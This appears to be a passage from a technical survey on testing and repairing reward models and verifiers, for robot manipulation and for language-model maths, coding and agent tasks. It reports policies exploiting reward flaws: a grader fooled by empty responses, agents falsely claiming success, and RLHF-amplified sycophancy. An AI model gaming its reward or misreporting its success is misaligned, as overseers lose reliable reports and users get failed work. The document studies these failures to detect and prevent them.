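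The initial policy had learned from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on several rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run. One reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame. Another, included for comparison, used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives average changes in percentage points over three to five runs.

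| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes became more common in all five runs trained on Robometer, and in three further runs on another computer. A team that tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the training worked.

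The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The researchers ran the policies trained in simulation on a physical copy of the cabinet, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's measurement in 10.0%. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement.

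To find the cause, the researchers rescored stored attempts under different instructions. An instruction to pick up a cup brought the scores close to zero, so Robometer does use the instruction to identify the kind of task. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the upper one. Robometer had not learned to connect the name of a drawer with the right drawer in the picture.

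### How an average hid the fault

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a reward model separates successes from failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

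As *CriticHack* points out, that figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Let $w$ be the share of all failures that involve the wrong object. The overall AUROC is then

$$A = w\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{other}},$$

where $A_{\text{wrong}}$ compares successes with wrong-object failures only, and $A_{\text{other}}$ compares them with the remaining failures. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $w = 72/424 \approx 0.17$. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against the wrong-object ones:

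$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850 .$$

Robometer's scores barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one, but that comparison counted for only 17% of the overall figure. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

A reward model with a good overall AUROC can still give its highest scores to failures. The researchers repeated the study from a second starting policy and collected 20,992 attempts from before and during training. Robometer's overall AUROC on these was 0.813, yet 13 of its 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures, in which the robot used the wrong drawer.

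### What training will make more common

A separate AUROC for each kind of failure would have exposed the fault, but it doesn't show what a policy will learn. For that, *CriticHack* uses a formula for the ideal result of a common kind of training. The training maximises the average reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

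where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy gives each trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

This reweighting, called an exponential tilt, multiplies the original probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of optimisation is $1/\beta$. At zero strength the probabilities don't change, and as the strength grows, high-scoring attempts take a larger share of the total probability.

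In the drawer task, for example, suppose every attempt scores exactly the average for its kind and the strength is 2, so each share is multiplied by $e^{2r}$.

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

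These numbers show how successes and wrong-object failures can both become more common during training. Wrong-object failures score slightly below successes but far above the other failures, which make up most of what the policy does at the start. Training therefore replaces those other failures with successes and wrong-object failures. The numbers aren't a forecast, because the strength of 2 is arbitrary and real scores vary within each kind of outcome.

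Under weak optimisation, the condition for growth is simple. For any outcome $c$ with probability $p_\beta(c)$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \quad\text{when } 1/\beta \text{ is close to } 0 .$$

An outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. Here the overall mean is 0.32, and the differences from it are +0.32 for successes, +0.29 for wrong-object failures and −0.14 for the rest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to flatter their users. It also treats picking the best of several answers as a way of shifting probability towards high scores, so the effect can appear without further training of the policy.

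To forecast the effects of training, the researchers reweighted the 512 individual attempts, choosing the reweighting strength that reproduced the actual gain in Robometer's score. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Across all eight runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The forecast for wrong-object failures may have been too low because training can produce new behaviour, while reweighting can only change how often the policy does things it already did.

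The result of strong optimisation depends more on which outcome has the highest scores. In another set of experiments, the policy could change only by choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered its movements. In one such run on Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would have revealed the problem.

### A check before training

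Because the formula needs only the initial policy's behaviour, a team can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

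The check used between 120 and 512 attempts in these studies, at most a tenth as many as one training run. A person can label that many videos of a real robot by hand.

The right comparison group depends on the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so it is compared with all attempts. In a stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, and this failure is compared with successes.

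Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. The check therefore predicted a problem only when a similar-looking decoy was in the higher-scoring position. In another arrangement, the policy trained with both a similar-looking decoy and a blue one, and the target's position scored higher on average.

| Task | Reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, comparison group | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate |
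|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
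| Stacking, two decoy colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All seven predictions were right, but the researchers made two of them after training, namely those for the drawer task with Robometer's ordinary score. (The 0.45 is the average of the separate figures for the two decoys.) The stacking results are the most convincing because swapping two cubes changed the prediction, and the result changed to match.

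The choice of comparison group is a weak point of the check. If the researchers had compared wrong-object stacks with all attempts, they would have predicted an increase in all three stacking rows, since the overall means were only 0.30 to 0.34, and two of those predictions would have been wrong. If they had compared wrong-object failures with successes in the drawer task, they would have missed the main result, because 0.61 is below 0.64. They could work out the right group because they knew how their policy chose a cube. Finding the right group may be much harder for a general-purpose policy with many tasks.

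The check also works only if someone names the failure and the initial policy commits it. A mistake that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, such as hiding the nuts under the plate, has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 512. If it did appear, its mean score would rest on one or two examples. Even a common failure can have few examples. On the real arm, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for the initial policy's wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. The check therefore gave the right warning, but the 0.59 came from ten videos.

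### Repairing a reward that fails

Keeping the policy closer to its starting point doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from it. A more promising repair changes the reward model's input. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting state, renders the video frames again and has Robometer score the new frames. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still shut, so the attempt looks like a failure.

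On the drawer task, repairing the reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. In the worst stacking arrangement, it lowered their mean from 0.67 to 0.01. The check therefore predicted no extra wrong-object failures in either task. Both predictions were correct, bringing the total to nine out of nine, seven of them made before training. Success at stacking rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer.

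Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem. A cruder rule gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. Under that rule, 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes would get no reward because they nudged another drawer, and training on it cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset objects, and it would hide any damage to them. If a robot knocks a glass off the table while opening the right drawer, the new frames show the glass back in its place. A team that cares about such accidents needs a separate penalty for them.

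Another repair is to train a small classifier on labelled attempts. The researchers used 384 simulated attempts, including some by policies that earlier training had already optimised; 91 of the 384 succeeded. Training the second starting policy on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave 15.5 points, so Robometer added nothing measurable. For a single task, a few hundred labelled attempts of the right kind were more useful than a general reward model trained on a million trajectories.

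These results all come from two simulated tasks with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real-robot trials covered only the drawer. The nine predictions also share tasks, starting policies and a training method, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests.

### Which failures to hold out

A test set should contain attempts by the policy that the team intends to train, on the tasks it will practise. Evidence from language models suggests that this matters a great deal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the results of training a policy on it. Accuracy on a public benchmark was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training set, and was negatively correlated with the results.

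The team should also keep some whole categories out of the reward model's training data. For example, it can train the model on drops and missed grasps but hold out every recording in which the robot puts an object in the wrong place, to test whether the model recognises a kind of failure it wasn't trained on. Holding out random recordings doesn't test this, because near-copies of each mistake remain in the training data. The team should likewise hold out all recordings from some robots and rooms to test the model on new ones.

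The failures in the test should be mostly natural. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench so that 75% of its failures arose without anyone arranging them, because a model can detect the traces that an editing method leaves. They also sampled each type of failure within each source, so that the most common type wouldn't dominate. A team can include a few synthetic negatives if it reports the results on them separately.

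Each failure should be paired with a similar success. For example, a video of a robot wiping a table with an empty gripper should be paired with a video, from the same camera, of a robot wiping the same table clean. Otherwise the reward model may tell the two apart by the background.

### What to measure for each use

| Use of the score | Main measurement | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among attempts or actions | How often the highest-scoring candidate is the best one | A random choice |
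| Filtering recordings | Share of true successes among those kept | The share before filtering |
| Stopping a failing attempt | Share of failures caught early enough to prevent harm, at a fixed rate of false alarms | Alarms at random times, at the same rate |
| Reinforcement learning | Mean score of each kind of failure against the attempts it could replace, and the share of falls detected by cause | A clock, and a model that always predicts a rise |

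When a reward model will be used to choose the best of several attempts, the test should use the same number of candidates as the real task. Rare false positives affect the choice much more when the model picks the best of 100 attempts than when it picks the better of two. When the model will be used to filter recordings, someone should also watch a sample of those it rejected, because a filter can keep almost only real successes while discarding every unusual one.

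A reward model used for reinforcement learning needs the most thorough test. Its score should fall at the right time and stay low until the robot has repaired its mistake. *RoboValue* tests this with attempts in which the robot tries to correct a failure and doesn't succeed. A model that raises its score for the attempted correction would teach a policy to make mistakes and then go through the motions of correcting them.

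None of these measurements fully replaces a trial run. Wan and colleagues found that researchers validate a robot's reward model in three ways: by its agreement with human labels, by the quality of the policy it trains, and by how it behaves under a search for its errors. The most efficient order is to check agreement with labels first, then search for failures that the model scores highly, and then train a policy briefly while a person labels the results. Agreement with labels is not enough on its own. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used successive versions of a language-model judge to train policies and found that the version with the highest accuracy on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train on.

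### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of policy, reward model, camera and prompt that was tested. In RRM-Bench-1K, changing only how the researchers queried a general-purpose model moved its combined score for rises and falls by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving a different camera into the main position also changed many of the predicted directions. A new test is needed after any change to this combination, including an update to the reward model, and for each new task.

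The policy changes throughout training, so the team should label new attempts at regular intervals. A good early result may not last. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a policy's rating on a separate measure of quality peaked at 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. That was lower than the 542 of a policy trained on the same judge without the judge's extra training.

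These labels should come from a person or a simulator that doesn't use the reward model's score, and they should record each kind of failure separately. Small samples can miss a serious change. If wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25%, comparing 100 attempts before with 100 after has about an even chance of showing a clear difference. With 200 of each, the chance is about 80%. The team should draw these attempts at random to measure the rate, then separately watch the highest-scoring attempts to look for new false positives.

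If the team adds those false positives to the training data, as in the retraining loop, it can no longer use them to test whether the reward model catches new failures. It needs to test the next version on fresh attempts from the current policy, and also on the old failures in case the model no longer catches them.

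## Scoring wrong answers and failed tasks by language models

Wrong answers from language models are easy to collect, and in subjects such as maths a program can label them by comparing each final answer with the known one. The reward models used to score these answers, often called verifiers, still give high scores to some wrong ones, partly because the automatic labels contain errors and partly because policies start making new kinds of mistakes.

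### Outcome verifiers

An outcome verifier predicts whether a whole answer is correct. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured the benefit of training one. A language model proposed several repairs for each software issue, and a verifier chose which to submit. Replacing the untrained verifier with a trained one raised the share of issues resolved from 31.9% to 36.5%, with the same model writing the repairs.

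The basic recipe comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 school-level problems, a dataset called GSM8K, and used about 7,500 of them for training:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on the problems and their written solutions.
2. Sample 100 new solutions to each problem and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
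3. Train a second model to predict the label.

The generator writes 100 solutions to each test problem, and the system submits the one the verifier scores highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

Although the verifier was trained on roughly 750,000 labelled solutions, accuracy rose only until the number of candidates reached 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, so the verifier may have relied on fairly coarse cues.

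The labels contain errors too, since a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and a wrong program can pass a weak set of tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined a policy rewarded for passing such tests. About 8.8% of the rewarded programs failed a stricter set. An audit confirmed that 48% of these were wrong, or about 4% of all rewarded programs. Many of the others failed because of problems such as time-outs or faults in the stricter tests.

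*Checking the Checkers* gives a formula for how such errors weaken reinforcement learning. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^- .$$

If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7, so the training signal is weaker but still favours right answers. This assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. If it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, then $\rho^+=1$ and $J=-0.1$ for that kind, and the policy gets a higher average reward for that mistake than for a right answer.

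### Wrong answers that look right

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested verifiers that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic, and found that hard negatives helped most on unfamiliar material. Adding them to the training data raised AUROC only from 0.956 to 0.961 on familiar material, but raised the average across six unfamiliar datasets from 0.74 to 0.85. The errors in those public test sets were deliberate alterations of correct translations, so the gain on natural mistakes could be smaller.

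Choosing negatives this way goes back at least to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which trained a process reward model to score every step of a solution instead of only the whole. If a solution correctly derives $5x = 6x - 14$ and then concludes that $x = 7$, an outcome label marks the whole solution wrong, while step labels mark only the last line wrong.

People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to create a dataset called PRM800K. Training used the labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. To score a whole solution, the method multiplies the probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90, but if one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to 0.09.

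Lightman and colleagues showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions so that they wouldn't spend time on obvious mistakes. These solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. A program found these false positives, and people only had to locate the error. In the robot version of this loop, a person has to watch the highest-scoring attempts to find out which ones failed.

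Measuring the benefit with human labels would have been too expensive, so the team used its largest reward model to label data for smaller ones. A small model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team then filled 80% of each training set with the highest-scoring wrong answers and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random, which the team estimated by comparing the slopes of fitted lines. The model trained on the largest set did slightly worse than its line predicted, perhaps because that set included too much of the pool of solutions. Retraining the small scoring model between rounds was unstable and brought no improvement.

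In self-training, a model writes solutions and learns from the correct ones. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also uses the incorrect ones, which other methods threw away, by training a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. It ran for three rounds, with 16 new solutions per problem in each. The generator improved between rounds, so its remaining mistakes became harder to spot.

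V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in maths and 4 to 12 in programming. It also gained more from extra candidates at test time than a version that collected all 48 solutions in one round. This suggests that mistakes from an improving generator are more useful than the same number from a fixed one.

### Labelling a step by trying to finish the solution

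*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that good step labels were still particularly important for locating the first mistake in a solution, and that a model trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very poorly.

The most common automatic method comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. A language model starts from the step in question and finishes the solution $N$ times, usually eight. If $c$ of the continuations reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

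$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c \ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0.\end{cases}$$

A wrong step can get a good label if a continuation repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* illustrates this danger with a solution to a problem that asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly finds that $10{,}101 = 3 \times 7 \times 481$, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since $481 = 13 \times 37$, the right answer is $3 + 37 = 40$.

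Suppose a model generates eight continuations from the step that states that 481 is prime. Five use the claim and reach 484, while three check it, find the factors and reach the correct answer, 40. The step's soft label is 0.375, the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 because at least one does, even though the step is false.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

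$$1-(1-p)^8 ,$$

which is 57% at $p=0.1$. That is true of a wrong step that the model repairs one time in ten, and also of a correct step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it one time in ten. The label measures the chance of eventual success, as a value model does, and not whether the step is correct.

The paper's first remedy is to have a language model read the successful continuations. Any continuation that succeeded by correcting the step then counts as a failure. In the example, all three successes become failures and both labels fall to 0. The second remedy is to train a reward model on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs too much from the model's score, and repeat this several times. The model trained on the original labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100. The first remedy lowered this to 42.6, and both together lowered it to 35.8.

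### Filtering the labels, and what ProcessBench measures

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of whether a model can find such mistakes. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the model must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on the correct response, and about 30% of candidate solutions were dropped because they didn't. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one.

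The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. These errors are a problem for methods that infer step labels from final answers alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, assumes that every step of a successful solution is correct, then tests what happens when up to 20% of those solutions contain errors.

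*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of step labels. The last column gives the average accuracy when the reward model picks the best of eight answers.

| Source of the labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model that checks each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
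| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two measures rank the sources in opposite orders. The best-of-eight measure checks only the final answer, so a reward model gains nothing by marking down a solution that reached the right answer through a mistake. A simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than any of the three sources.

Their fix, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if the sampled labels and the language model's labels give the same location for the first mistake. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and training on them worked about as well as training on all the language model's labels. With a larger filtered set of 1.5 million, the team's 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter model reached 78.3.

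Filtering removes doubtful labels without correcting them. In the example with 481, the language model would probably mark the false step as wrong, but the step's hard label is "correct", so the filter would remove the whole solution. The filter therefore tends to discard mistakes that later steps can repair, and some of these may be useful hard negatives.

Newer methods are also designed to improve the labels. On ProcessBench, the two remedies in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* raised F1 from 30.4 to 44.3 and then to 57.4. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) scores a step by how far it moves the model towards the known answer. This method reached 34.6, compared with 27.7 for sampled labels in the same experiment. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds wrong solutions around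 a chosen first mistake and checks them with a symbolic prover, so the location of the mistake is certain.

A general reasoning model can check steps better than models trained on step labels. In tests by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) scored 87.9 when prompted to check each step, well above the group's own models.

### Graders that credit an answer with no solution

A grader can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it has the correct answer for reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of introductory text with no solution, and the grader, a 72-billion-parameter language model, kept rewarding them. In later tests, many graders made the same error, including leading commercial models of the time. Some accepted most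 of the responses without an answer.

The team reduced false positives on empty responses by adding synthetic negatives to the grader's training data. It took 20,000 questions from the existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had a language model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. For one kind of empty response on a general reasoning benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model without grader training had a false-positive rate of 20.3%. The rate was 10.9% after training on the original 160,000 examples and 2.0% after training on those plus the 20,000 new ones. None of the empty responses in the test appeared in the added data.

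The retrained grader still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, so it hadn't just learned to reject more. These negatives resemble clipped robot videos, because each shows a good start with the rest missing. They worked well because the policy had exploited that same fault. The experiment gives no reason to expect them to help with complete solutions that contain a subtle mistake, which are a different kind of failure.

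### Judges of what an agent did

Language-model agents operate websites, phones and other software, so whether they succeeded can depend on events that their final message doesn't mention. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this by inserting single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't detect these faults, because its input was the same as for the clean runs. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs and the same share of the clean ones. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

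Agents also report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that they did so in nearly half their failures in some parts of tau2-bench, a set of agent tasks. Five language-model judges, tried with several prompts, detected these false reports with an AUROC of at most 0.65, because they relied on signs such as a confident closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't trained on. On a second benchmark, the classifier reached 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the judges.

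This is good evidence for training a judge on labelled failures from the setting where it will be used. But the classifier also relies on wording, so a policy trained against it could probably learn to avoid the telltale words and still fail.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the larger reference test. It uses 1,302 attempts by four agents at web tasks, which experts labelled for success, side effects and needless repetition. None of the 12 language-model judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each accepted as successful had failed.

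In one attempt, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right box, put it in the cart and stopped. The judge's explanation described a purchase that never took place. In another, the agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. Fixed rules more often made the opposite error of rejecting successful attempts. One rule rejected a correct answer naming Acadia National Park because the agent had put the name in a full sentence. The rules had a precision of 83.8% but missed 44% of the successes.

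Experts also miss details. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 attempts labelled as successes in AgentRewardBench and judged 8 of them failures. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to choose an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists similar mistakes by LLM judges on phone tasks, such as overlooking a condition like "nearest" or accepting a screen that merely looks right.

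Side effects are harder to detect than failure. On 292 attempts from the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that general language models detected repetition with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but side effects with scores of only 27% to 34%. The side-effect scores are uncertain because only 19 of the attempts had side effects.

Judges are more accurate when they look for more evidence. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a vision-language judge accepted 15.4% of failed phone tasks and 27.9% of failed desktop tasks. A verifier that inspected the application itself before deciding accepted 7.7% of the failed phone tasks. It left 18% of attempts undecided, which counted as failures. By the formula for $J$, the difference in average reward between success and failure on the phone tasks is 0.54 with the judge and 0.80 with the verifier.

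Asking the same judge several times is cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that accepts an attempt only if every answer is yes. But repeated questions don't remove a blind spot, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains. Suppose a judge accepts nine in ten failures with probability 0.1 and always accepts the tenth. Its average false-positive rate is 19%. If every failure had that same rate, three independent checks would accept 0.7% of failures. In fact they accept

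$$0.9\times 0.1^3 + 0.1 \approx 10.1\% .$$

A judge from the same model as the policy may be especially likely to accept the policy's wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

### What carries over to robots

Training a verifier on the task also helps agents that act in a physical or simulated space. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a vision-language model didn't help such an agent choose between actions until it was fine-tuned. With the small fine-tuned verifier, the success rate of a policy about 20 times its size rose from 30% to 38%. Robotics teams can also copy the practice of labelling the most convincing failures first and collecting new ones as the policy improves.

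The automatic labels are much harder to produce for robot tasks. A poured cup of nuts has no answer key, so a person or a reliable sensor has to determine whether the attempt failed. Sampling eight continuations from one step is easy with text, but on a physical robot someone would have to put every nut back in the same place eight times. A simulator can reset the nuts automatically, but the labels would have the same fault as in mathematics. If the robot can pick spilled nuts off the table, some continuations succeed and the spill gets a good label.

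Even a verifier trained on many failures may not recognise new ones. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* tested its verifier on wrong programs that were less and less like the wrong programs it was trained on, keeping the software issues the same in each test.

| Source of the wrong programs | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Kinds of alteration used in training | 91% |
| Kinds of alteration held out of training | 84% |
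| A generator held out of training | 79% |
| Natural mistakes by other systems | 74% |

In the last test, the verifier accepted 78% of correct alternatives. If one in five candidate repairs is correct, it accepts 15.6% of all candidates correctly and 20.8% wrongly, so more than half of the repairs it accepts are wrong.

Wrong answers can be harder to detect when they come from a stronger policy. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators and found that weak generators often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which verifiers rejected easily. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors, and verifiers had more trouble with the ones that remained. Even millions of failures from an early policy may therefore include few examples of the errors a verifier will have to score later.

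*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one way to keep a verifier up to date as the proof-writing model improves. The team spent more computation on checking the proofs that were hardest to verify, used the results as labels and retrained the verifier. This works when the mistake is in the text and more checking can find it. Analysing the same video again won't reveal a spill if the nuts landed behind the plate, where no camera could see them.
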